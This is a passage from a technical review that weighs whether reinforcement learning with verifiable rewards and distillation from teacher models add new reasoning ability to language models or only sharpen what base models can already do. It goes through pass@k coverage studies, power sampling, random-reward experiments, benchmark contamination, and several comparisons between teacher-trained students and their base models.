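After 150 steps, accuracy on unseen problems had more than doubled and coverage had hardly changed. Most of the loss of coverage came later. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but only 3 on unseen ones, so the model was increasingly learning those specific problems. Part of the loss of coverage may therefore be due to overfitting to a small training set.

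Yue and colleagues also compared six RLVR algorithms. On unseen problems, the trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model. These controlled runs support the claim that RLVR adds little coverage more strongly than the claim that it destroys coverage.

RLVR also fell far short of turning all of the base model's coverage into accuracy. Yue and colleagues measure this shortfall with a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's accuracy. They report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the unseen problems, although the scores in their appendix imply gaps of 41.0 to 45.3.

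Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained models fell behind the base model at large k only because their output was less varied. When they raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little, but the base model still led at large k. By contrast, a distilled student had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

### Why hard problems give so little signal

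This outcome is unsurprising, because GRPO needs both a success and a failure on a problem to learn from it. Take a problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.003, and suppose that it writes 8 solutions per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' runs. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^8 ≈ 0.024

or about 2%. The other 98% of the time, the problem has no effect on the reward-driven update. With 32 solutions the chance is still only 9%. A problem with p = 0.1 provides a usable group 57% of the time.

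*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the chance that a group of G solutions to one problem contains both a success and a failure. If each solution succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is highest at p = 0.5. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model already solves fairly often. When a group of eight contains a single success, GRPO gives it about seven times the weight of each failure, so a hard problem provides a strong signal, but very rarely.

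Training on easier problems also changes the network that has to solve the hard ones. Yue and colleagues suggest that solutions that depart from the base model's usual patterns are nearly always wrong, so RLVR teaches the model to avoid them. Such a solution would occasionally have been right on a hard problem, so making them less likely would explain how accuracy can rise while coverage falls.

But this arithmetic treats each problem separately. If practice on easier problems raised p on a hard one from 0.003 to 0.03, the chance of a usable group would rise from 2% to 22%, and the model could start learning from the hard problem directly. The replies to Yue and colleagues depend largely on whether practice on easier problems improves performance on harder ones.

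### Sharpening without any training

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, sharpening the model's output directly should give a similar improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, takes the base model's probability for each complete solution and raises it to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

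Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with probability 0.4, and another leads to two continuations with probability 0.3 each. The second opening has total probability 0.6, so a low temperature strongly favours it. Power sampling favours the first, because 0.4⁴ is greater than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. It is more likely to choose an opening that leads to one very probable solution than one that leads to several less probable solutions.

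Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model generates a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this ten times before moving to the next block. The algorithm uses no reward, correct answers or training.

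| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
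| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. Because power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, the base model must already have had the ability to reach these scores. Lowering the temperature alone gave 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500 with power sampling. Power sampling takes more compute because the model generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer.

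The comparison with GRPO has two weaknesses. Karan and Du ran GRPO only on mathematics problems, and it barely worked for Phi even there, so the 60-point lead on HumanEval mostly reflects a failed training run. MATH500 also leaves little room for RLVR to show a new ability, because Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of it within 256 attempts. The experiment shows that sharpening can account for most of RLVR's gain on problems within the base model's range, but it doesn't show what RLVR can do on problems outside that range.

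### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards that carry little or no information about mathematics. In one run, each solution received a reward of 1 or 0 at random. In another, the model earned a reward only for matching a wrong answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
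|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability behind the 21-point gain must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it writes but cannot run. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code more often would have raised accuracy by about 8 points, so most of the gain must have another source.

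Some of the gain probably comes from how the model presents its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on this test end in repetition, which can prevent the model from giving a final answer. The same paper found that putting one worked example in the prompt, with no training, raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, more than the random rewards achieved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting before anyone claims that it improves reasoning.

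In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token with probability 0.9 reaches 1 before the limit applies. Clipping therefore holds back increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and over many random updates the model drifts towards what it was already likely to write. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls this explanation unsettled. It mentions a competing study that found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains in other model families as well.

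### Did Qwen remember the test?

Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that these rewards helped Qwen because it had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems.

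Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, with long expressions of random numbers and operations. On these, random rewards did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. Correct rewards raised performance above the best that the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts. That is some evidence against pure sharpening, but the untrained model might have matched the trained one with more attempts, such as 256.

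Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest that memorisation explains some of the gains. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or incorrect rewards helped a Llama model on two of its tasks, even though that model almost never reasoned in code.

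The contamination problem weakens Shao and colleagues' results the most. It may also affect Karan and Du's scores on MATH500, because power sampling favours highly probable text, which includes memorised solutions. It weakens Yue and colleagues' case less, because the largest gap they describe is on Minerva, where the 7B Qwen models could complete only about 1 of 272 truncated problems. Yue and colleagues also found similar patterns with Llama and in programming.

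### Longer training and stricter scoring

One reply is that the RLVR runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen a model's coverage. Yue and colleagues' longer runs narrowed it, but they used only 2,000 problems, so they don't test long training on a broad range of tasks. Yue and colleagues also found that 32 solutions per problem gave slightly better coverage than 8, although the base model still had better coverage at large k. They leave open whether much larger RLVR runs would overtake it.

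Another reply is that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers with bad reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), among others, as finding that RLVR encourages correct reasoning when the measure accounts for the steps as well as the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used the language model Claude to judge about 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers.

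At large k, even a low rate of lucky answers can raise pass@k substantially. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time, but with sound reasoning only 0.2% of the time. Its pass@256 is 92% if we count every correct answer and 40% if we also require sound reasoning. A model that succeeds less often by luck could therefore have better coverage than the base model on the stricter measure, but worse on the usual one.

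Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand and found no sign that the base model relied more on luck than the trained one. The stricter measure may reduce the base model's lead in mathematics, but that would not explain why the same pattern appears in code, where lucky guesses are rare.

### Learning to combine known steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the sharpening view more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They take a model that can already apply functions such as f and g separately, and use RLVR to train it to apply one to the result of another. They conclude that the model acquires a new skill, combining functions. They also report that this skill carries over to a different task, provided the model already knows that task's basic steps. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not have this effect. According to a comment posted with the paper,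 the trained model's pass@k advantage shrinks on easy problems but widens on hard ones, which is the reverse of what the sharpening view predicts.

This could happen because short problems give the model more correct solutions to learn from. If a model gets each step right half the time, it solves a two-step problem in a quarter of its attempts, and a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of including a success. For a twelve-step problem, that chance is 0.2%. Training on short chains gives the model practice at linking steps, and if that practice carries over, the model can begin to solve long chains too.

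Other experiments show that skills trained with RL can carry over to longer problems than those in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs improved scores on chains of three problems for models of every size tested, for example from 46% to 74% for an 8B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model. These scores are averages over eight samples, so they show higher accuracy but not necessarily wider coverage. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RLVR, the model could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the operations in ways it had not practised, though some arrangements stayed difficult.

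Reinforcement learning has also clearly failed to extend what models can do in some experiments. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and then tested them on problems that needed two of the skills together. The models failed in almost all cases. On problems that needed a new strategy, their scores stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) started with models that could already do the individual steps and trained them with RLVR on chains of three to five parts. RLVR extended the skill to these longer chains if a model had first seen some worked examples with two parts, but produced no improvement otherwise.

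*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the models succeeded at different rates at the start. RLVR can strengthen a way of combining steps that occasionally works, but if every attempt fails, it has nothing to strengthen. *OMEGA*'s models had practised the skills only separately, so they had received no reward for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

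A model that goes from almost never solving ten-step problems to solving many of them has gained coverage, even if it could already do each step. This is more than sharpening as Yue and colleagues describe it, because the base model would not have produced the complete solutions in any realistic number of attempts.

### A few teacher traces where RLVR gets stuck

Cai and colleagues accept that RLVR stalls on problems where every attempt fails, so they add solutions from a teacher. They sample each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solves. A teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on the solutions before a round of GRPO. They repeat the process three times, so each model trains on 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

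The new method was tested on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, coverage was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after the new method.

Some of the scores are hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is already a distilled reasoning model, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts before this training. Qwen3-8B did worse than the older Qwen2.5-7B. Such low scores suggest the models were reaching their output length limit or giving answers in the wrong format, in which case part of the gain may come from fixing those problems. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. The trained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 is 63.9% in one table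 and 46.1% in another.

Even if the gains are real, they do not show that reinforcement learning widens coverage on its own. The method also includes distillation, and Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's traces alone, so the contribution of each part is unknown. Yue and colleagues had already suggested that reinforcement learning might go further if it started from a distilled model, because distillation gives the model better solutions to build on.

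### Small models and modest budgets

All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study has 32 billion. Their own training runs used 2,000 problems and at most 450 steps. They limit their conclusion to "current RLVR methods" and say that better exploration, larger runs or repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result.

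Frontier models of 2026 solve problems far harder than those on AIME, which is consistent with the sharpening view because their base models are also much stronger and might solve some of the same problems given enough attempts. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because nobody seems to have published coverage figures for the base model behind any closed frontier system.

Developers of large open models have begun to publish figures of this kind. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) evaluates an 80-billion-parameter base model using pass@k with many samples, because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts. It reports that the measure also works well for Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 base model, which can occasionally solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt. A test for sharpening would need to compare such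 a base model with its RLVR version on the same problems, with the same number of attempts. The paper also finds pass@k most informative after a "reasoning stage" in training, so a high score for a base model of this kind may partly reflect reasoning data it has already seen.

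## The case for transfer: students that solve what their base model could not

Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only if the model writes it, but a teacher can supply solutions that the student would hardly ever find by sampling. Suppose a problem depends on a step that the student gives a probability of 0.001. That step will rarely appear during reinforcement learning, but a teacher's trace includes it on every pass through the data. The student's loss is also largest at that step, at about 6.9 (−ln 0.001), compared with about 0.1 for a token that it already gives a probability of 0.9.

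On the transfer view, students learn such steps well enough to use them on new problems. If so, distillation should raise coverage as well as accuracy, because the student will solve problems that its base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

### A student that leads its base model at every k

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper also supplies the main evidence for sharpening. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its reasoning model R1. The student's pass@k was clearly higher than the base model's at every k they tried. Oat-Zero-7B, an RLVR model trained from the same base, lost its lead over the base model on AIME 2024 once both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from the teacher and that current RLVR does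 not bring in new ones.

If a few hundred attempts are enough to show that RLVR adds nothing to the base model, they are also enough to show that distillation adds something. A defender of elicitation can answer that the two curves would meet at a larger k. They eventually would, but the case for sharpening relies on the same values of k.

The prompts are a more serious problem. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, and report that the answers were often badly formatted or made no sense. This makes their conclusion about RLVR safer, because the base model overtook the trained one despite this handicap. But it makes their conclusion about distillation less safe, because a student that has learned the format wastes fewer attempts. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* that the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 with the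 bare question, but only 4.7% and 5.8% with two common prompt templates. A drop of that size also affects coverage. If a poor prompt cuts the success rate on a problem from 0.01 to 0.003, pass@128 falls from 72% to 32%.

R1's students also typically write far longer answers than base models do. A longer answer gives the student more computation per attempt and more chances to correct itself, so the same number of attempts does not mean the same amount of computation. The comparison doesn't control for length or format, so other experiments have to.

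### DeepSeek's students and reinforcement learning on the same base

The 7B student is one of six. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes fine-tuning each for two or three epochs on the same 800,000 samples. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for five of the students and for their teacher.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
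| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 22.8 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 56.3 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | | 79.8 | 70.0 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The 32B student trails its teacher by 7 points on AIME 2024 but by 20 on AIME 2025, an exam held after DeepSeek released the students. The newer exam may be harder in ways that affect smaller models more, or the older one may be more similar to the problems the students trained on. In either case, AIME 2024 understates the gap between student and teacher.

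DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on smaller models, but its distilled students did better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). That result depends on how good the reinforcement learning is. For models trained from the Qwen2.5-32B base, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 93.6% for DAPO-32B, a strong RLVR model, and 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled student. Another RLVR model from the same base averages only 85.1%, probably because its training questions were too easy. The two leading scores are both above 90%, so hard problems can make little difference to this comparison.

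Comparing accuracy cannot settle the dispute. If distillation beats reinforcement learning by 10 points, it may have taught the student something new, or it may just be better at drawing out what the base model could already do.

### The Qwen3 comparison

A cleaner experiment starts both methods from the same checkpoint and also measures coverage. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, both using only mathematics and programming problems. On-policy distillation provides a training signal even when all the student's attempts at a problem fail.

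| | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

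*Qwen3 Technical Report* takes the pass@64 scores as a sign that learning from a teacher's probabilities widens what the student can explore, while reinforcement learning does not. But the student gained only one problem on each exam, going from 27 to 28 on one and from 25 to 26 on the other. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so two extra problems could easily be luck.

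The experiment does show that the teacher's guidance is efficient. On AIME 2025 it added 23 points of accuracy, compared with 13 from reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the GPU hours (not counting those used to train the teacher). Prompts cannot explain the difference, because both copies started from a checkpoint that could already use the format. Length is also unlikely to explain it, since that checkpoint already wrote long traces, though the Qwen team doesn't report answer lengths. But the entire gain in accuracy could come from eliciting what the checkpoint could already do, since it solved 90% of AIME 2024 within 64 attempts and the distilled copy's accuracy is 74.4%.

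### When a better teacher narrows coverage

Later work shows that on-policy distillation does not always widen coverage. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight student-teacher pairs, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Accuracy rose in all eight. With the largest number of attempts, coverage also rose in both programming pairs, from 52.3% to 59.5% and 70.1%, and in both factual-question pairs, from 29.1% to about 38%. In mathematics, it fell in three of the four pairs, by 2.5 to 7.9 points. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the only true base model among the students, gained 7.8 points of accuracy on AIME 2024, but its pass@1024 dropped by 16.7 points, or five problems.

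The reversal follows from how pass@K weighs problems. If training changes the success rate p on a problem by a small amount Δp, then

change in pass@K ≈ K(1 − p)^(K−1) × Δp

At K = 1,024, the multiplier is about 368 for a problem with p = 0.001 and practically zero for one with p = 0.1. Coverage therefore depends almost entirely on problems the student hardly ever solves, and an update that helps with problems it solves more often may make it slightly worse at the rarely solved ones. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the teacher is more accurate on every problem.

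The usual training objective may contribute. At each position in the student's solution, it penalises

Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over possible next tokens a, P is the student's probability and Q the teacher's. Because each term is weighted by P, a token that the student almost never writes has little influence. If the student gives a token 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5, this objective pushes the token's score up about 70 times more weakly than an objective weighted by the teacher's probabilities would. The student also rarely reaches the places in a solution where the teacher would do something unfamiliar. The objective cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ge and colleagues tried five variants, including one weighted by the teacher, and found losses of coverage with several.

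Their programming results are better evidence for transfer than anything in the Qwen3 comparison. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 2.3 points with one attempt per problem and by 18.8 points with 512. If distillation had only sharpened the model, the gain would have shrunk with more attempts, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. But Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, which may have narrowed the range of problems it could solve, so distillation may have restored an ability that the original base model had. Sampling that base model 512 times on the same problems would show whether it could already solve them.

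### 920 traces against tens of thousands of problems

Hu and colleagues started their comparison from a true base model and gave it a fair prompt. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the solutions for five epochs. They did not filter the solutions, so about 15% had wrong answers. They compared this student with three published RLVR models trained from the same base. One of the tests was the February 2025 round of HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. It postdates both the base model and DeepSeek-R1, so neither can have memorised it.

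| | Base model | SimpleRL-32B | ORZ-32B | DAPO-32B | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | | 8,000 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 16.8 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 8.3 | 10.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@8 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 74.7 |
| HMMT 2025, accuracy | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 |
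| HMMT 2025, pass@8 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA, accuracy | 34.9 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Tokens per HMMT answer | 969 | 1,190 | 10,940 | 11,978 | 16,609 |

Distillation took a few hours on 16 processors. The RLVR runs typically needed more than 64 processors for over 48 hours.

Hu and colleagues gave the base model the bare question, which was the best of the three prompts they tried, so the prompt explains little of this gap. Length is harder to rule out, because the student's HMMT answers are about 17 times as long as the base model's. Giving the base model 17 attempts for each of the student's would roughly match the number of tokens. Its pass@17 was not measured, but each further attempt adds less than the one before, so pass@17 can be at most 17/8 of pass@8, or 21%. That is below the student's single-attempt accuracy of 34.6%, so spending extra tokens on more attempts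 would not close the gap on HMMT. The same calculation gives a limit of about 49% for AIME 2025, just below the student's 50.0%, and about 70% for AIME 2024, well above the student's 61.2%. Length could therefore account for the whole difference on AIME 2024, the oldest exam.

Seventeen short attempts are not equivalent to one long one, since a model cannot build on an attempt it has discarded. Two of the RLVR models had also learned to write at length, but longer answers alone did not bring them up to the student's level. On MATH500, ORZ-32B and the student both averaged about 4,200 tokens, and the student scored 93.8% to ORZ-32B's 90.7%. On AIME 2024, the student wrote 1.4 times as much as ORZ-32B and scored 19 points higher.

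The experiment's eight attempts per problem are too few to rule out the objection about k. By the same reasoning as before, the base model would need at least 52 attempts to match the student's 65.0% on HMMT, and it might need a few hundred or even thousands. The objection is serious on AIME 2024, because Yue and colleagues found that even the 7B base model of the same family solved 23 of the 30 problems (77%) given enough attempts. That is not far below the 32B student's pass@8.

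The science scores fit elicitation better than transfer. ORZ-32B scored 57.7% on GPQA without a teacher, and the student scored 60.0%, so nearly all of the student's gain must have been available from the base model. The teacher made a much larger difference in competition mathematics.

### Counting changes of approach

To find out what the student had learned from the 920 traces, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o count how often the model tried a different approach in each answer and how often it reflected on its progress, such as by noticing an error or doubting its method. On AIME 2024, the student averaged 7.9 changes of approach and 7.6 reflections per answer, far more than the base model or the RLVR models.

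Counts per answer rise with length. On MATH500, the student tried a new approach 5.4 times in an average of 4,239 tokens, and the base model did so less than once in an average of 603, so their rates per token could be the same. But DAPO-32B wrote longer answers than the student on that test and still showed fewer of these behaviours, so length is not the only cause of the student's higher count. The instructions to GPT-4o may also inflate that count, because their examples included phrases such as "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here", and the student has learned to write in that style.

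To check whether the student had picked up only the phrases, Hu and colleagues blocked it from generating "wait", "but", "maybe", "alternatively" and a dozen similar expressions. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 34.6% to 26.4% on HMMT, still far above the base model's. Both behaviours became less frequent but did not disappear. In one answer the student switched to Chinese to express the same doubts.

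None of this proves that the behaviours were new. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model and the RLVR models also change approach and notice mistakes, only much less often, and they write of "activating" these behaviours with a small amount of data. If distillation elicits what the base model can already do, we would expect rare behaviours to become routine. But RLVR should also strengthen any rare behaviour that leads to correct answers, and the elicitation view has difficulty explaining why thousands of RLVR training steps did not make these behaviours common.

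### Past the first thousand traces

Adding more traces should keep raising scores if the traces teach something new, but the gains should stop once the ability is active if the traces only elicit what the base model can already do. The way scores grow with the number of traces should therefore distinguish the two views. For Qwen students, it supports elicitation more than advocates of transfer might expect.

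Hu and colleagues' student and DeepSeek's 32B student share a base model and a teacher. The main difference is that Hu and colleagues used 920 samples and DeepSeek used 800,000.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 samples | 61.2 | 50.0 | 93.8 | 60.0 |
| 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The larger set gave a clear advantage only on AIME 2024. The scores come from papers with different test settings, so a gap of a few points means little. But a large benefit from 870 times as much data should have appeared on the newer exam too. DeepSeek's samples also had to serve purposes other than competition mathematics, which may explain part of the result.

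Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer dataset. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, they trained the Qwen3-8B base model on either 1,000 traces from the *s1* project or 100,000 from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of 1.2 million. The average score over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500 was 63.9% with the small set and 65.8% with the large one. Cutting about a fifth of the tokens from the middle of the OpenThoughts3 traces raised the average to 67.5%, about as large a gain as came from using a hundred times as many traces. They suggest that the student fills in the missing steps from its own knowledge. However, the two datasets differ in more than size, and including MATH500 in the average hides changes on harder problems because the student scores above 93% on it. Sun and colleagues looked at hard AIME problems separately and found that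 accuracy kept rising well beyond a thousand traces before it levelled off.

Steady gains as the training set grows don't by themselves rule out elicitation, since a student can become more reliable at something it could already do. An early plateau doesn't rule out transfer either, because a thousand long traces contain millions of tokens and may be enough to teach a reusable skill. Students that barely improve after training on a small set are more informative. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 17,000 traces from R1 hardly improved Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek trained the base version of that model on its 800,000 samples, and the resulting student scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 and 89.1% on MATH500, compared with 6.3% and 54.8% for the ordinary instruct version.

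That 89.1% is also higher than the 73.6% of MATH500 problems that Cai and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved in 256 attempts. If their figure were sound, the student would solve more problems in one attempt than a model that already follows instructions solves in 256, and few objections about k, prompts or length would remain. But their coverage scores are doubtful, so someone would have to repeat the measurement. Even without that comparison, it is hard to argue that training merely activated an ability Llama already had. Training on 17,000 worked solutions failed to bring the ability out, so it was not latent in the sense of needing very little information from training, whatever the base model might produce in a thousand attempts.

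## What a teacher adds: facts, reasoning habits or ways of combining steps

The elicitation and transfer views first disagree about what a student gets from its teacher. A teacher's solution to a geometry problem may use a theorem the student never learned, show a habit such as testing a result on a small case, or combine familiar steps in an order the student would hardly ever have found. If students only pick up habits, distillation is elicitation, because checking one's work helps only a model that already knows the mathematics. Everyone would count new theorems as transfer. The dispute is over whether new combinations count too, as in the earlier example of a twelve-step problem in which the base model could already do every step.

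Real traces mix facts, reasoning habits and ways of combining steps, so a rise in a student's score does not show which of them caused it. Two research groups tried to separate them and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues chose training problems whose solutions should teach a student new habits but no new mathematics. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, invented an artificial arithmetic so that they could control which facts and combinations each model had seen.

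### Solutions to problems the student could already solve

Kim and colleagues used a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as the student. They sampled 256 answers from it for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and kept only the problems it got right at least once. QwQ-32B then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the team trained the student on up to four correct ones per problem. They reasoned that these solutions could teach the student QwQ-32B's way of reasoning but no new mathematics, since it could already solve the problems. They compared this student with DeepSeek's, which was trained from the same base model on 800,000 samples that probably did contain new mathematics.

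The habits-only student's accuracy on MATH500 was 68%, up from 60% for the base model, but its coverage did not improve. On AIME 2025 it led the base model when both had few attempts, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17 (56.7%) and no more with 512. Experiments with a 3B model showed the same pattern.

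The difference was clearest on problems that the base model rarely solved. It had answered 18 of the MATH500 problems correctly between one and four times in 256 attempts. The habits-only student never solved 7 of these, and DeepSeek's student never solved 2. If the base model's successes were spread evenly between one and four, an unchanged model would miss two or three of the 18 by chance in all of 256 new attempts, so 7 is probably more than luck. The model trained with RLVR never solved 3, which is close to what chance would produce, so these 18 problems are weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' claim that RLVR sacrifices the hardest problems.

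They conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it adds new knowledge. But their filter removed only about 210 training problems, because the base model solved the other 97.2% within 256 attempts. One correct answer in 256 could come from a clumsy method or a lucky guess, so it does not show that the model knew the method in QwQ-32B's solution. The habits-only traces may therefore have contained some new mathematics.

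The amount of training, rather than the novelty of the traces, might explain the gap between the two students. One learned from at most 29,000 solutions to problems from a single collection, and the other from 800,000 samples by a different teacher. A fairer test would train two copies of the base model on equal numbers of solutions by the same teacher, one on problems the model can already solve and the other on problems it can't. Cai and colleagues' method comes close to the second condition, because it adds teacher solutions for problems that a model rarely or never solves, but some of their scores are hard to trust.

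### A model's own correct answers

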